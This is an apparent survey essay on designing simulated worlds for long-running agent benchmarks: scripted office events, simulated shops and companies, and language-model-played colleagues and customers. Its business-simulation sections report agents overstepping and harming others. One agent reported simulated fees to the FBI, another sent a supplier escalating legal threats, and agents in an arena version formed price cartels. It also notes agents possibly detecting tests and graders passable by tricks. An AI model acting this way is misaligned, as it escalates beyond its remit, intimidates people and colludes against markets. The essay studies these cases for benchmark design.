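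Other designers leave the agent fewer choices. Gaia2's instructions specify when the agent should report to the user and what it may do if a friend proposes another time. According to its annotator guidelines, such precision makes it hard to keep a task realistic without giving away the solution. Gaia2 also allows messages between the user and the agent in only one branch of each event graph. Many simulated companies avoid the problem by starting again. *WorkWorlds* (2026) notes that two earlier company benchmarks reset or rebuild the environment for every task, so one task's results never become the next one's starting point. This removes the reason for testing over several days.

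Events can also have conditions. For example, Gaia2 can cancel a taxi only if the agent has booked one. *DynaWeave* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automated the method to produce training material, turning fixed tasks into 2,095 changing scenarios. A particular action by the agent, a time on the simulated clock, or a random draw can trigger an event, but only if the state allows it. A hotel room can sell out just after the agent has seen that it is free. The checks have to change with the events. If a user moves a meeting from 15:30 to 16:00, the original check would reject the right answer, and deleting the check would allow any time, so the system rewrites the expected time, but only in runs where the user moved the meeting.

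Making events depend on conditions keeps the world coherent, but it means that different agents face different tests. An agent that never books the taxi, for example, doesn't have to deal with the cancellation. The timing of events can also look odd. *SCLATE* (2026) traces a Gaia2 scenario in which the agent fills a shopping basket for a party, asks a friend called Kaida to confirm the plan, and reports to the user. The report triggers Kaida's reply one simulated second later, asking for cheaper items and a different day. This keeps the reply from arriving before the agent has finished its first round of work. But it also means that Kaida answers just after the agent messages someone else, and an agent that sees this often enough may well recognise that it is being tested. Only 3 of 15 combinations of model and harness passed the scenario.

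The easiest events to write are those that make sense whatever the agent did. A typhoon, a new copper price or a fire department's report needs only one version. The head of purchasing can ask "Where are we with the supplier?" whether or not a call took place. These events rarely contradict anything, but if a script contains nothing else, the agent's colleagues never react to its work. They don't complain about a cancelled call or thank the agent for a saving, and they send the same emails whether it is rude or polite.

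In the purchasing assistant's week, the copper price and Thursday's budget cut can be the same whatever the agent does, the delivery notice can depend on whether the agent placed an order, and simulated colleagues can write the replies that need to refer to the agent's messages. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of desktop work, similarly injects prepared emails and chat messages during a task, and in some tasks it adds a simulated user who knows a limited set of facts.

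### The work of writing a scripted world

Each *ClawMark* task starts as a single program file containing the daily messages, starting records, overnight changes and checks. Every silent change must have at least one check to show whether the agent noticed it. The team then collects or makes the evidence, such as policy documents, voice memos, photographs of whiteboards and scanned forms. The finished benchmark contains 1,072 of these items.

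Each task then goes through three to five rounds of review. People inspect the evidence, and AI audits look for damaged files, checks that an agent could pass by a trick, and checks that don't match the task. In every round, two models also attempt the whole task, and a separate AI reviewer reads what they did. These runs expose flaws that are hard to spot by reading the task, such as ambiguous instructions, checks that run before the change they depend on has taken effect, and checks that reject a correct answer because it isn't worded exactly as expected. Reviewing 100 tasks therefore takes 600 to 1,000 complete episodes, about as many as the 700 in the published comparison of seven models.

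Before release, the team runs the checks twice on the same frozen copy of the services, and both runs must give identical verdicts and messages. The team redesigns or drops any task that fails this test more than twice. The rule guarantees that a difference in score comes from what the agent left behind and not from the grader. A check that is wrong in the same way each time would still pass. The rule also doesn't make the agents repeatable. Kimi K2.6 scored between 68.4 and 71.2 over three full runs of the benchmark.

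Better tools reduce the labour. Froger and colleagues report that their graphical editor, which flags events with impossible timings or no cause, made writing scenarios about five times faster. *CoworkEnv* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the request, the records and the checks for office tasks that serve as training material. A program then tests each grader on invented logs. The grader must give full marks to a log that meets every condition, zero for completion to an empty log, and zero for safety to a log with a forbidden action. If a test fails, the model receives the error and writes the task again.

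Such tests show that the grader follows the specification. They would not catch the email about the cancelled call, because the agent never cancels the call in any of the invented logs. *ClawMark*'s trial runs could catch it only if one of the two models happened to cancel the call.

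## Simulated markets and businesses that run for a year

A designer or a language model has to write new emails and documents for every day of a simulated office, but a simulated shop can calculate each day from the one before. Its state is a short list of numbers, such as the cash balance, the price of each product and the units in stock. A few fixed equations update the list each day, so day 300 takes no more work than day 3. Sales reports and bank statements draw on the same list, so they agree however long the episode runs.

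The agent also has little to do each day. *EcoGym* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated shop with four kinds of action and at most four actions a day. A full year takes roughly 1,500 to 2,000 steps, no more than the purchasing assistant takes in a working week.

### One day in a simulated shop

The following update is a simplified version of *EcoGym*'s, for a shop that sells only canned drinks:

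demand = b · m · (p / p₀)^η

sales = the smaller of (demand + noise) and stock, in whole units

stock tomorrow = stock − sales + deliveries

cash tomorrow = cash + p · sales − daily fee − payment for new orders

Here b is the usual number of cans per day, m adjusts for season and weather, p is the agent's price and p₀ is a reference price. The elasticity η is a negative number that sets how strongly buyers react to the price.

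Suppose b is 10, a sunny Saturday makes m 1.25, the reference price is $2.00 and η is −2. The agent charges $2.50, so demand is 10 × 1.25 × 1.25⁻² = 8 cans. Random noise adds one, so customers want nine, but the shop has only seven and sells them all for $17.50. The agent pays a $2 fee and orders 24 cans at $1.20 each, for delivery in three days. Cash goes from $500 to $486.70 and stock falls to zero. The shop can't sell anything at any price until the cans arrive, but the agent still has to pay the fee.

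The agent sees its price, sales, stock and cash, and has to infer the rest. Saturday's record shows seven sales but not the two customers who left with nothing, so an agent that treats sales as demand will order too little.

Fixed equations also make a simulated shop easier to run than a real one. With an elasticity of −2, the most profitable price in any season is twice the wholesale cost, or $2.40 here, as long as there is enough stock. An agent that works this out in January can use the same pricing rule all year.

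### Vending-Bench

The best-known simulated business is the vending machine in *Vending-Bench*, which Backlund and Petersson (2025) built at their company, Andon Labs. The agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2. It searches the web for products, orders them from wholesalers by email, and directs a second agent, which stands in for someone on site, to fill the machine's twelve slots and collect the cash. Each tool call moves the clock forward five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

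A language model and code together determine sales. For each product, GPT-4o chooses a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. The simulator stores these three values and reuses them for every later sale instead of querying the model for them again. Code then adjusts sales for the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety on offer (too many options can cut sales by up to half). Finally, it adds noise, rounds the result and caps it at the stock in the machine.

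The wholesalers' behavior is less constrained. If the agent writes to a real company's address, GPT-4o writes a reply overnight based on the agent's message and web search results about the company. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) object in *CEO-BENCH* that a supplier played by a language model can reward an agent for unrealistic promises. An agent may then earn more by being persuasive than by running the business well.

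Each run lasted up to 2,000 messages, or about 1,000 turns if half the messages came from the agent. Most runs used around 25 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and took five to ten hours of real time. The number of simulated days depended on how many messages the agent used per day. The longest-lasting model, o3-mini, reached day 222.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for one person who played for five hours. But its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. Many of the breakdowns began on the delivery date given in a supplier's email. Agents tried to restock that morning, got an error because the storeroom was empty, and concluded that something had gone badly wrong. The world was coherent, because the goods did arrive later that day, and a person would probably have waited a few hours.

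Running out of memory doesn't seem to explain the failures. The agents could see only the last 30,000 tokens of their history, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its history passed that limit. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with more memory did worse than agents with less.

### What the second version changed

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the successor, which always runs for a full simulated year. It adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is now the account balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. The original also counted unsold goods at their wholesale price. Stock left on the last day is now worth nothing, so a good agent has to run it down in December.

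An Andon Labs slide from May 2026, reproduced by AI Engineer (2026), lists a run at 2,000 turns and the other benchmarks at 175 or fewer. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a third-party summary, gives 3,000 to 6,000 messages, which fits if each turn is two messages. It also gives 60 to 100 million output tokens, but this is more likely to be the total that the model reads and writes. If it were all output, the model would write 30,000 to 50,000 tokens per turn, the length of a short book. At the summary's figure of $100 per million output tokens, the business would also be charged $6,000 to $10,000, after starting with $500.

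In their 2026 paper, Chen and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 finished the year with about $5,700 on average. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, about eleven times Fable 5's average, though it calculated that figure rather than having a person play the game.

### Four other simulated businesses

Later designs mostly use larger sets of equations instead of suppliers who write emails. *CEO-BENCH* simulates a software company for 500 days. *RetailBench*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), simulates a supermarket. *YC-Bench* has the agent run a startup that takes on contracts, and *EcoGym* simulates a shop, a freelance worker and an online content platform.

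| World | State | Random | Hidden from the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO-BENCH, 500 days | Individual customers in 26 groups, product quality, reputation, cash | New customers, research results, outages, rivals' launches | Customers' satisfaction and budgets, rivals' schedule |
| *YC-Bench*, one year | Eight employees, six clients, contracts, payroll | Only what the random seed sets in advance | Which clients are dishonest |
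| *RetailBench*, 180 days | 96 products, age of stock, five suppliers per product, cash | Purchases, delivery times, returns, news | Supplier quality, effects of news, demand rules |
| *EcoGym*, one year | Shop: cash, stock and orders. Freelancer: money, energy, stress and skills. Platform: users and content | Includes noise in shop sales and in the platform's user numbers | Includes price sensitivity, the burnout threshold and the platform's growth rules |

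In CEO-BENCH, the agent starts with $1 million and no customers. A customer subscribes if the product's quality is high enough for the price, and pays again every 30 days. Advertising and research cost money immediately but bring in revenue weeks later. Each part of the simulator has its own random number generator. If they shared one, an extra market study in March could use up a random number and change the outages in April, so two runs would differ in luck as well as decisions.

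Sixteen models had three runs each. Only three models finished any run above $1 million: Claude Fable 5 with $12.6 million in its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. Best runs are a poor measure of reliability. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, went bankrupt around day 190 in both of its other runs.

A simple program with fixed prices and fixed spending made $15.8 million, more than any of the models, but it had two advantages. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of it on the same random seed that the models faced and reported the best one. The program also looked up the most effective advertising channel in the simulator's own table, while the agents had to work it out from their sales records.

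*RetailBench* produced a similar gap. Five of the seven models went out of business before day 180, even though Zhang and colleagues counted only each model's best run. GPT-5.5 ended with the highest net worth of the seven, 24,351, less than the 30,000 it started with. A rule-based program reached 131,510, but it could read supplier quality and the effects of news directly. The agents could judge quality only from returns and reviews, and they mostly chose by price. They picked the cheapest of the five suppliers for 56% of order lines and the best for 22%, barely above the 20% expected from random choice.

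In *YC-Bench*, about a third of the clients offer jobs that grow to at least three times their stated size once the agent accepts them. These clients pay well, so the agent can identify them only by remembering which jobs went wrong. Five of twelve models made a profit on average. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, turning $200,000 into $1.27 million. The simulated year took 3 to 70 minutes of wall-clock time, depending on the model.

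In *EcoGym*, no model led in all three worlds. Gemini 3 Pro earned the most as a shopkeeper and Claude Sonnet 4.5 attracted the most daily users to the platform. GPT-5 Mini came first of eleven models as a freelancer and last as a shopkeeper. The freelance and platform scores come from single runs, so some of the ranking may be luck, but GPT-5 Mini's results suggest that running a business takes more than one skill and that none of these worlds can measure it alone.

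### Replayed prices and reactive prices

A simulated business also needs prices or customers from outside, and designers can either copy them from history or compute them. The purchasing assistant's copper price could come from a real week in the past. It would then move as it did in the real market, and every agent would face the same prices.

The drawback is that the agent's actions don't affect later prices. This hardly matters for a small manufacturer, because one month's cable order does not move the world price of copper. But it would ruin the test for an agent that trades thousands of tonnes, which could buy any quantity without driving the price up and earn profits that no real market offers. A model's training data may also include accounts of the period that show which way the price went next.

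*RetailBench* replays one part of its world and computes another. The number of customers who come in each day follows the records of Dominick's, a grocery chain, from the 1990s. What they buy depends on the agent's prices, its choice of products for the shelves, and reviews and news. If G is the combined appeal of the products in a category, the chance that a visitor buys from it is

G / (1 + G)

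With 1,000 visitors and G = 0.25, the store sells about 200 units in that category. If the agent raises its prices and G falls to 0.10, it sells about 91. The number of visitors each day comes from the record, so a store whose shelves have been empty for a month gets as many visitors as a well-run one. The record also limits the length of an episode. It covers over 1,500 days, from the store's opening in September 1991 to the end of 1995, which is enough for the thousand-day runs that Zhang and colleagues designed the benchmark to support.

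The alternative is to fill the market with simulated traders. Each follows a rule, such as buying when the price looks low or when it has been rising, and the price goes up when buyers outnumber sellers. The agent's orders then affect the price, as they would in a real market. But the size of the effect depends on the rules the designers chose, and small changes to those rules can make a large difference.

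Suppose the agent's order raises the copper price by $10 a tonne, and simulated traders who follow trends respond with orders that raise it by half as much the next day. The price rises another $5, then $2.50, and so on, for a total of $20. If each day's rise is 90% of the last instead of half, the total is $100. At 110%, the price never settles. All three markets are coherent, but at most one of them can match the real copper market. Designers therefore have to check the simulated traders against real data, for example by comparing how far prices move in each market after orders of various sizes.

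In CEO-BENCH, rival companies launch better products at random times, which raises customers' expectations. Each rise is the larger of a random draw and a share of the agent's recent general improvements, so the rivals can also react to the agent. When Chen and colleagues removed the rivals, the task became much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They treat the rivals' strength as a way to set the difficulty, so an agent's profit in this market doesn't predict what it would earn against real competitors.

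Other agents can play the competitors. *AutoVend* (2026), a more recent vending benchmark, describes an "Arena" version of Vending-Bench 2 in which several agents run one machine each. Latent Space's introduction to an interview with the founders of Andon Labs mentions agents forming price cartels. Real companies also form cartels, but copies of one model may agree on a price more easily than rival firms would. Prices in such a market reflect the models' tendencies as much as supply and demand.

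### What a narrow world can show about long-run conduct

These worlds are good for testing whether an agent follows its own decisions. In *YC-Bench*, the agent can see only its last 20 turns and a notepad. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down a correct formula for checking whether a job was feasible and a rule to take one job at a time. On the next turn it accepted four jobs without inspecting any, and at one point it had 16 under way. Grok 4.20 noted that it had a month of money left and should avoid a certain client, then took a job from another client whose jobs had never succeeded. Both agents would have appeared to show good judgement if the test had ended after they wrote their notes.

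These simulations can also show whether an agent follows up on its actions. In *RetailBench*, GPT-5.5 took further action within seven days on 44% of the products it had repriced or reordered, while the rule-based program did so on 99%. A low follow-up rate isn't always a fault, since a well-priced product may need no further attention. But the agents dealt with fewer than eight products a day on average, while the two stores that survived sold about 32.

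A short test also misses slow payoffs. In its best CEO-BENCH run, Claude Fable 5 spent its balance down from $1 million to about $626,000 by day 30, before the company started to grow. An evaluator who stopped there would have ranked it below an agent that did nothing. When Chen and colleagues shortened the task to 50 days and told the agents so, no model made a profit. They take this as a sign of weak short-term planning, though 50 days may also be too short for most investments to pay off.

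Narrow simulations handle actions outside their equations poorly. In its shortest Vending-Bench run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that its business had failed and emailed notices of closure. The simulator could not represent a closed business, so it kept charging $2 a day. The agent mistook the charges for theft and reported them to the FBI. Its reaction was extreme, but the simulator had also let it announce the closure without stopping the charges.

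The same gap limits what evaluators can learn about honesty and harm from these tests. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier increasingly wild legal threats over goods that had in fact arrived. The published rules don't penalize threats, so the final balance reflects the missed sales and the daily fees. A real supplier might have stopped deliveries or called a lawyer. An evaluator can judge the agent's conduct by reading the emails, but can't tell from the score whether the threats would have helped the business. Andon Labs and Anthropic have since let an agent run a small real shop in *Project Vend*, where the people it deals with can react in ways that nobody programmed.

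## People played by language models

Simulated colleagues can answer messages that no script anticipated. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), an early benchmark set in a simulated company, lets agents message colleagues through RocketChat, an open-source program similar to Slack. The colleagues have information that the task description leaves out, so the agent has to ask for it. By default, Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays all of them.

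The purchasing assistant has four colleagues played by language models, and the value of its test depends on how they reply over five days. If a warehouse clerk forgets Monday's stock count by Wednesday, the world becomes incoherent, and if an accountant agrees to everything, the task becomes easier than real purchasing work.

### What the model receives and returns

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the simulator has to describe the whole person again for every reply. The warehouse clerk's prompt could have four parts:

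- The role: the clerk runs the warehouse and writes short messages.
- The goal: the clerk wants to avoid a recount before the weekend.
- Private facts: there are 200 metres of cable on the shelf, and the next delivery is due on Wednesday.
- The conversation so far, ending with the agent's latest message.

The model returns the clerk's next message. In some designs it can also edit a file or end the conversation.

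The conversation grows with every exchange. When it no longer fits in the model's context (the text the model can read at once), the simulator has to drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary. Suppose that on Monday the agent asks the clerk to set aside 60 metres of cable for a repair, and the clerk agrees. The overnight summary includes the discussion of cable stock but not the promise. On Thursday the clerk tells the agent that all 200 metres are free, even though the agent still has Monday's promise in its inbox.

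Every prompt includes the role description, so the facts in it are fairly safe. Anything the character promised or made up exists only in the conversation, and a summary can omit it. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (2026), a review of research on game characters, reports that every paper that attempted memory across turns acknowledged this problem. The context fills up, summaries lose detail, and the characters eventually contradict themselves.

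### Four ways a colleague can go wrong

A model playing a colleague can drop the role and answer as an assistant. For example, the agent asks the production manager when the cable has to arrive, and the manager replies, "Happy to help! Shall I compare some suppliers for you?" Chat models are trained to play the assistant, and a badly labelled conversation history can make them return to that role. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) stores each message under its speaker's name and relabels it as "self" or "partner" before the next reply. Human raters found a speaker taking over the other's role in 9% to 82% of conversations with an ordinary concatenated history, depending on which two models were talking, and in none with the relabelled history.

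The second failure is self-contradiction, even when each message suits the role. The clerk reports 200 metres in stock on Tuesday and 350 on Wednesday morning, although nothing has arrived or left.

A simulated colleague can also abandon the goal in its prompt. The accountant is told to keep the purchase within budget, but approves an overspend after one polite request from the agent. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng et al., 2025) describes the same weakness in simulated therapy patients, who may go from depressed to cheerful after a single exchange. Real accountants change their minds too, so the evaluator has to judge whether the agent's argument would have persuaded a real one.

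Finally, a simulated colleague may know something that the real person would have no way of knowing. For example, the head of purchasing congratulates the agent on a 3% discount, but the supplier emailed the offer only to the agent. The message is true and contradicts nothing. This can happen when the simulator puts the log of the whole episode into every colleague's prompt. Leaving a fact out of the prompt is safer than telling the model to ignore it. *Trilemma* (2026) describes a simulated company on Slack in which AI assistants work for individual employees, and each assistant can see only what its employee can see.

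### Three scores for consistency

Abdulhai and colleagues use a second language model as a judge. J(x, y) is 1 if the judge labels text y as consistent with text x, and 0 if not. P is the simulated person's prompt, and r(1) to r(T) are the person's messages.

The prompt-to-line score is the share of messages that fit the prompt:

(1/T) · Σ J(P, r(t)), summed over t = 1 to T

The line-to-line score is the share of messages, after the first, that agree with every earlier message:

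(1/(T − 1)) · Σ min J(r(i), r(t)), summed over t = 2 to T

The minimum covers all earlier messages i < t, so a single conflict gives the message a zero.

The question-and-answer score uses K questions about the person, such as "Would this accountant approve an overspend?" The reference answer a(k) comes from the prompt. After each message, the judge's side infers a new answer b(t, k) from the conversation so far. The score is the share of these answers that match:

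(1/(TK)) · Σ Σ J(a(k), b(t, k)), summed over t = 1 to T and k = 1 to K

Averages like these suit a study of models better than a check on a test world. If the clerk writes ten messages and one contradicts an earlier one, the line-to-line score is 8/9, or 0.89. With one contradiction in 100 messages, the score is 0.99, although the world is just as incoherent. False alarms also become more likely as the conversation grows. If the judge wrongly reports a conflict in one comparison out of 1,000, the hundredth message has a 9% chance of being wrongly flagged, because the judge compares it with the 99 before it.

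Abdulhai and colleagues tested three small open models as students, therapy patients and conversation partners, in dialogues of 10 to 60 turns. When Gemma 2B played a student, it scored 0.93 for agreement with its own earlier messages but only 0.51 for agreement with its prompt. An evaluator who checked only for contradictions between messages would have missed that the model often departed from the student it was told to play.

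They then trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning. The model wrote a message, the judge scored it against the prompt, and the training made high-scoring messages more likely. According to the abstract, this cut inconsistency by over 55%, but the prompt-to-line score improved by that much only in open conversation (58.5%), compared with 37.6% for patients and 20.6% for students. The same score was both the training target and the main test, which favours the trained model, though human ratings of ten dialogues supported the improvement.

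The judge agreed with human raters more often than the raters agreed with each other, but the raters agreed only about 70% of the time. The scores can also penalise reasonable changes. A production manager who moves the delivery date because a customer has cancelled could lose points for inconsistency.

### Personas that fade

A model can drift from its assigned character back to its ordinary manner without any outright contradiction. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that characters became less faithful to their descriptions over long dialogues, and that their personality scores moved towards those of the same model with no persona. The decline was steeper in dialogues with a task to complete than in dialogues about the persona. Simulated office colleagues talk mostly about tasks, so they are probably at greater risk of this drift.

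*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) discusses two possible causes of drift. The role description becomes a smaller part of the text as the conversation grows, and training rewards models for being agreeable, which may draw them away from difficult characters.

A study in September 2026 compared several remedies for models losing the behaviour they were assigned to play. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 messages, 14 of them from the student. After every four messages, four judge models rated the student's recent behaviour on 18 symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54. The average started at 26 to 28 in every group. With no remedy, it fell to 7.6 by the end of the conversation, so most of the assigned behaviour had disappeared.

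| Text added before some of the student's replies | Cut in the rate of decline | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 |
| Two-sentence reminder of the role | 22–27% | 10.6–10.9 |
| Complete role description | 35–38% | 12.9–13.2 |
| Instruction about particular behaviours | 87% | 18.9 |

The ranges cover additions made on a fixed schedule and additions made only once the ratings had moved far enough from the first set. Waiting for the ratings to move gave no consistent advantage. For the instructions in the last row, another model compared the latest ratings with the first ones and wrote two to four sentences on which behaviours to show more or less.

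These instructions worked far better than the alternatives, but that may be partly because the model that wrote them used the same kind of ratings that measured the result. The average score in that group fell by 7.7 points, and roughly 6 of those were lost before the first correction could take effect, after the eighth message. An evaluator could start correcting sooner. Such corrections could keep the warehouse clerk brusque, but they would not restore a promise that was left out of the summary.

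Luo and Laban measure drift by interviewing the character. They ask about its concerns, emotions and motivation before the conversation starts, then ask the same questions again at turn t. If A(0) and A(t) are the two sets of answers,

drift(t) = 1 − cos(E(A(0)), E(A(t)))

E is a model that turns texts with similar meanings into lists of numbers that point in similar directions. The cosine is 1 when the directions match, so identical answers have a drift of zero. In conversations of up to 20 messages, relabelling the history reduced drift significantly in eight of nine comparisons across three models and the three topics.

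However, an interview can miss changes in behaviour. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) followed seven models through 18-turn conversations. The characters' self-descriptions stayed highly stable, but outside observers saw less and less of the assigned persona. A simulated accountant could still claim to be strict on Friday after approving every request since Wednesday. The formula is also a poor check on facts, because "200 metres in stock" and "1,200 metres in stock" may have very similar lists of numbers.

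### How simulated users differ from people

A simulated colleague who stays in character may still behave unlike a real one. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark with 165 retail and airline tasks. They had 451 people play the customers, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people.

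Simulated customers were easier to deal with than real ones. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Simulators tended to give all the necessary details at once and were less likely to blame the agent when something went wrong. In the purchasing office, a simulated production manager might open with the cable type, length, budget and delivery date, while a real one might write "need more of that cable, same as last time" and leave the agent to find out the rest.

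Zhou, Sun and colleagues scored how closely simulated users resemble real people, combining six measures of behaviour, task success and users' ratings of the agent into a score out of 100. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. Stronger general models were not reliably more lifelike, and four models trained to imitate users or people did no better. In a small trial of 50 tasks, adding a description of the known differences between simulated and real users to GPT-5-mini's prompt made some of its behaviour more human but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

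Both success rates come from an automatic check of the final database, but the human customers judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful. The comparison between people and simulators is still fair because the same check scored both, but neither rate measures how many customers were satisfied.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an agent's success rate depends on which model plays the customer. The study kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks of τ-bench and changed only the customer model. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A nine-point difference could easily reverse the ranking of two agents if their developers tested them with different simulators.

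They also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, who each played the customer in four of 18 selected tasks. The selection included three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, in five runs with a simulated customer, so the agent's average success rate with the simulator was 50%. With American participants the average was 45.2%, but the differences were much larger within individual groups of tasks. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time. Some of this difference is luck, because with only five runs per task, the agent may have failed every time by chance.

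The simulator was also a better stand-in for some people than for others. Among American participants, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated estimates were off by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Differences between the countries were not statistically significant.

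Simulated users also make substantive mistakes. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), a successor to τ-bench, human reviewers found user errors in 40% of retail conversations and 47% of airline ones. About 12% of retail conversations and 13% of airline ones had critical errors, which stopped the agent from completing the task. If the purchasing assistant had one conversation a day with each of its four colleagues, and each conversation carried an independent 12% risk of such an error, a five-day week would have a 92% chance of containing at least one. The overall error rate was much lower, at 16%, in a new telecom domain where customers have their own tools. This may be because customers can look up facts instead of having to remember or invent them.

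Newer models may do better, but an evaluator has to measure this for each simulator. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark in the same family, describes a sensible way to do this. Its designers had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the errors of several candidate simulators, each paired with strong and weak agents, and counted critical errors separately. They chose GLM-5.2, which had the lowest error rates with every agent and did not do better when the agent was also GLM-5.2.

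A weak simulator can also make a test too hard. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reports a success rate of 61% on τ²-Bench tasks when real people played the user. When simulators built on the small model Llama 3.1 8B played the user, it ranged from 7% to 40%. Evaluators therefore can't correct for simulated users by subtracting a fixed number of points from every score.

When one model plays every colleague in a simulated office, the colleagues may behave too much alike. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that language models tend to act as an "average persona". They reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that fewer than half explicitly checked how much the simulated people differed from one another. Most of those that did found less variation than among real people. Different role descriptions do not guarantee different behaviour, so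 an argument that persuades the simulated accountant may also persuade the head of purchasing.

### Ten deliberate faults

A high score for a simulator is useful only if the scoring method notices bad simulators. In November 2026, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested several methods by breaking simulators on purpose. They began with real sessions in which people and agents had worked together on documents, web apps and other products. A model replayed each person's part with a new agent, first normally and then with one of ten faults:

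- Two faults distorted comparisons between agents. The simulated user favoured one agent, or carried over the original person's dissatisfaction as a permanent trait.
- Three changed the course of the conversation. The user approved broken work, stopped early, or gave all the requirements at the start.
- Five changed the individual. The user pursued a different goal, forgot firm requirements, adopted another writing style, switched language, or helped the agent find bugs that the real person could not have diagnosed.

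A set of scores counted as detecting a fault if at least one score was reliably lower for the faulty replays. SimulatorArena and SWE-Together, two earlier evaluation suites, each detected six of the ten faults, and a third, VISTA, detected five. None of the three detected the fault in which the user favoured one agent. Their combined scores were higher for users who approved broken work than for normal users. In the purchasing office, such scoring would reward a head of purchasing who accepts an order for the wrong cable.

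Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then designed their own suite, which caught all ten. They built it in response to the gaps they had found, which makes the result less impressive. Catching a fault on average across many conversations is also much easier than identifying a single bad conversation. In one test, they set the pass threshold on their best score for individual replays so that only 5% of the faulty replays passed, but then only 10% of the normal ones passed.

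None of the ten faults makes the user contradict an earlier statement or reveal a fact that the person could not know. Both faults matter a great deal in a simulated office, so an evaluator who adopts one of these suites should add them. They could, for example, change the clerk's stock figure halfway through a conversation, or put the supplier's private offer in the prompt for the head of purchasing, and check whether any score falls.

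### From one conversation to a working week

Most of this evidence comes from single conversations of tens of turns. The persona studies with stated lengths ran for 10 to 60 turns, and Zhou, Hsu and colleagues capped their replays at 30 user messages. Abdulhai and colleagues leave consistency across several sessions to future work.

The main gap between these studies and the purchasing assistant's week may be what happens between messages. The clerk's messages are spread over five days, during which stock moves, other colleagues send mail, and the simulator may replace earlier conversations with summaries. A single conversation about a school day doesn't test the effect of any of these. The number of messages may matter less, because the assistant spends most of its 2,000 turns on files, web pages and the calendar. If the clerk writes ten messages a day, the week contains only 50, about as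 many as the longest dialogues in these studies.

Longer simulations exist, but they tend to measure other things. *The Agent's First Day* reports results for each simulated day, but its success rates and step counts describe the agent, not the people around it. *MiniCorp* (2026) mentions Emergence World, in which simulated characters with lasting memories govern themselves for weeks. The choice of language model alone determined whether they had a stable government or their population collapsed. This result about groups is important, but it doesn't show whether a particular character kept a promise made on the first day.

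An evaluator can fill some of the gap by adapting the existing scores. The line-to-line score already compares pairs of messages, so the evaluator can easily report same-day pairs separately from pairs on different days. If the clerk is consistent within each day but not between days, the overnight summaries are the likely cause. The evaluator can also plant a small promise on Monday, such as the 60 metres of reserved cable, and have the agent's side ask about it on Tuesday, Wednesday and Friday in separate copies of the world. This would show how long such facts survive.

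### Colleagues who can open the files

Much of what a colleague needs to remember is already in the office records, so the simulator can look it up there before each reply. *Cowork-Gym* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in simulated workplaces for training agents.

The simulated user has a private profile with five parts: a personality, a hidden goal, a limit on what the person can know, a history of the interaction, and a plan for when to raise certain points. The plan lists possible stages but does not fix the wording. After each stretch of work, the simulator reads the agent's response, the public conversation and the files that the user may see. It can then ask for a correction, reveal a new requirement or edit a file. The profile is kept outside the agent's part of the system, so the agent sees only the message and the changed file.

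Suppose the purchasing assistant saves a draft order for 800 metres of cable. The production manager opens it, sees that the next job needs 900, and asks for a change. In another run the draft is already for 900, so the manager raises a different point. The manager could also replace the production plan, and the agent would have to notice that its earlier calculation was out of date.

The files have to stay consistent when the user edits them, so a builder program records which ones depend on each other. Before release, another program tests the user's planned edits and looks for private information the agent could see. If it finds a fault, the builder tries to repair the environment. The system rejects any environment that still fails after a limited number of attempts.

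Zou and colleagues produced 64,888 such environments, but few of the resulting runs resemble a working week. In 67% of the raw runs, the user sent only one message. Among the others, 63% had two to four user messages and 14% had nine or more. Adding the longer conversations to the training data raised one model's score on *ClawMark* from 69.3 to 72.5. This suggests that the conversations are useful for training, but an agent's score doesn't measure whether the simulated users would stay consistent from Monday to Friday.

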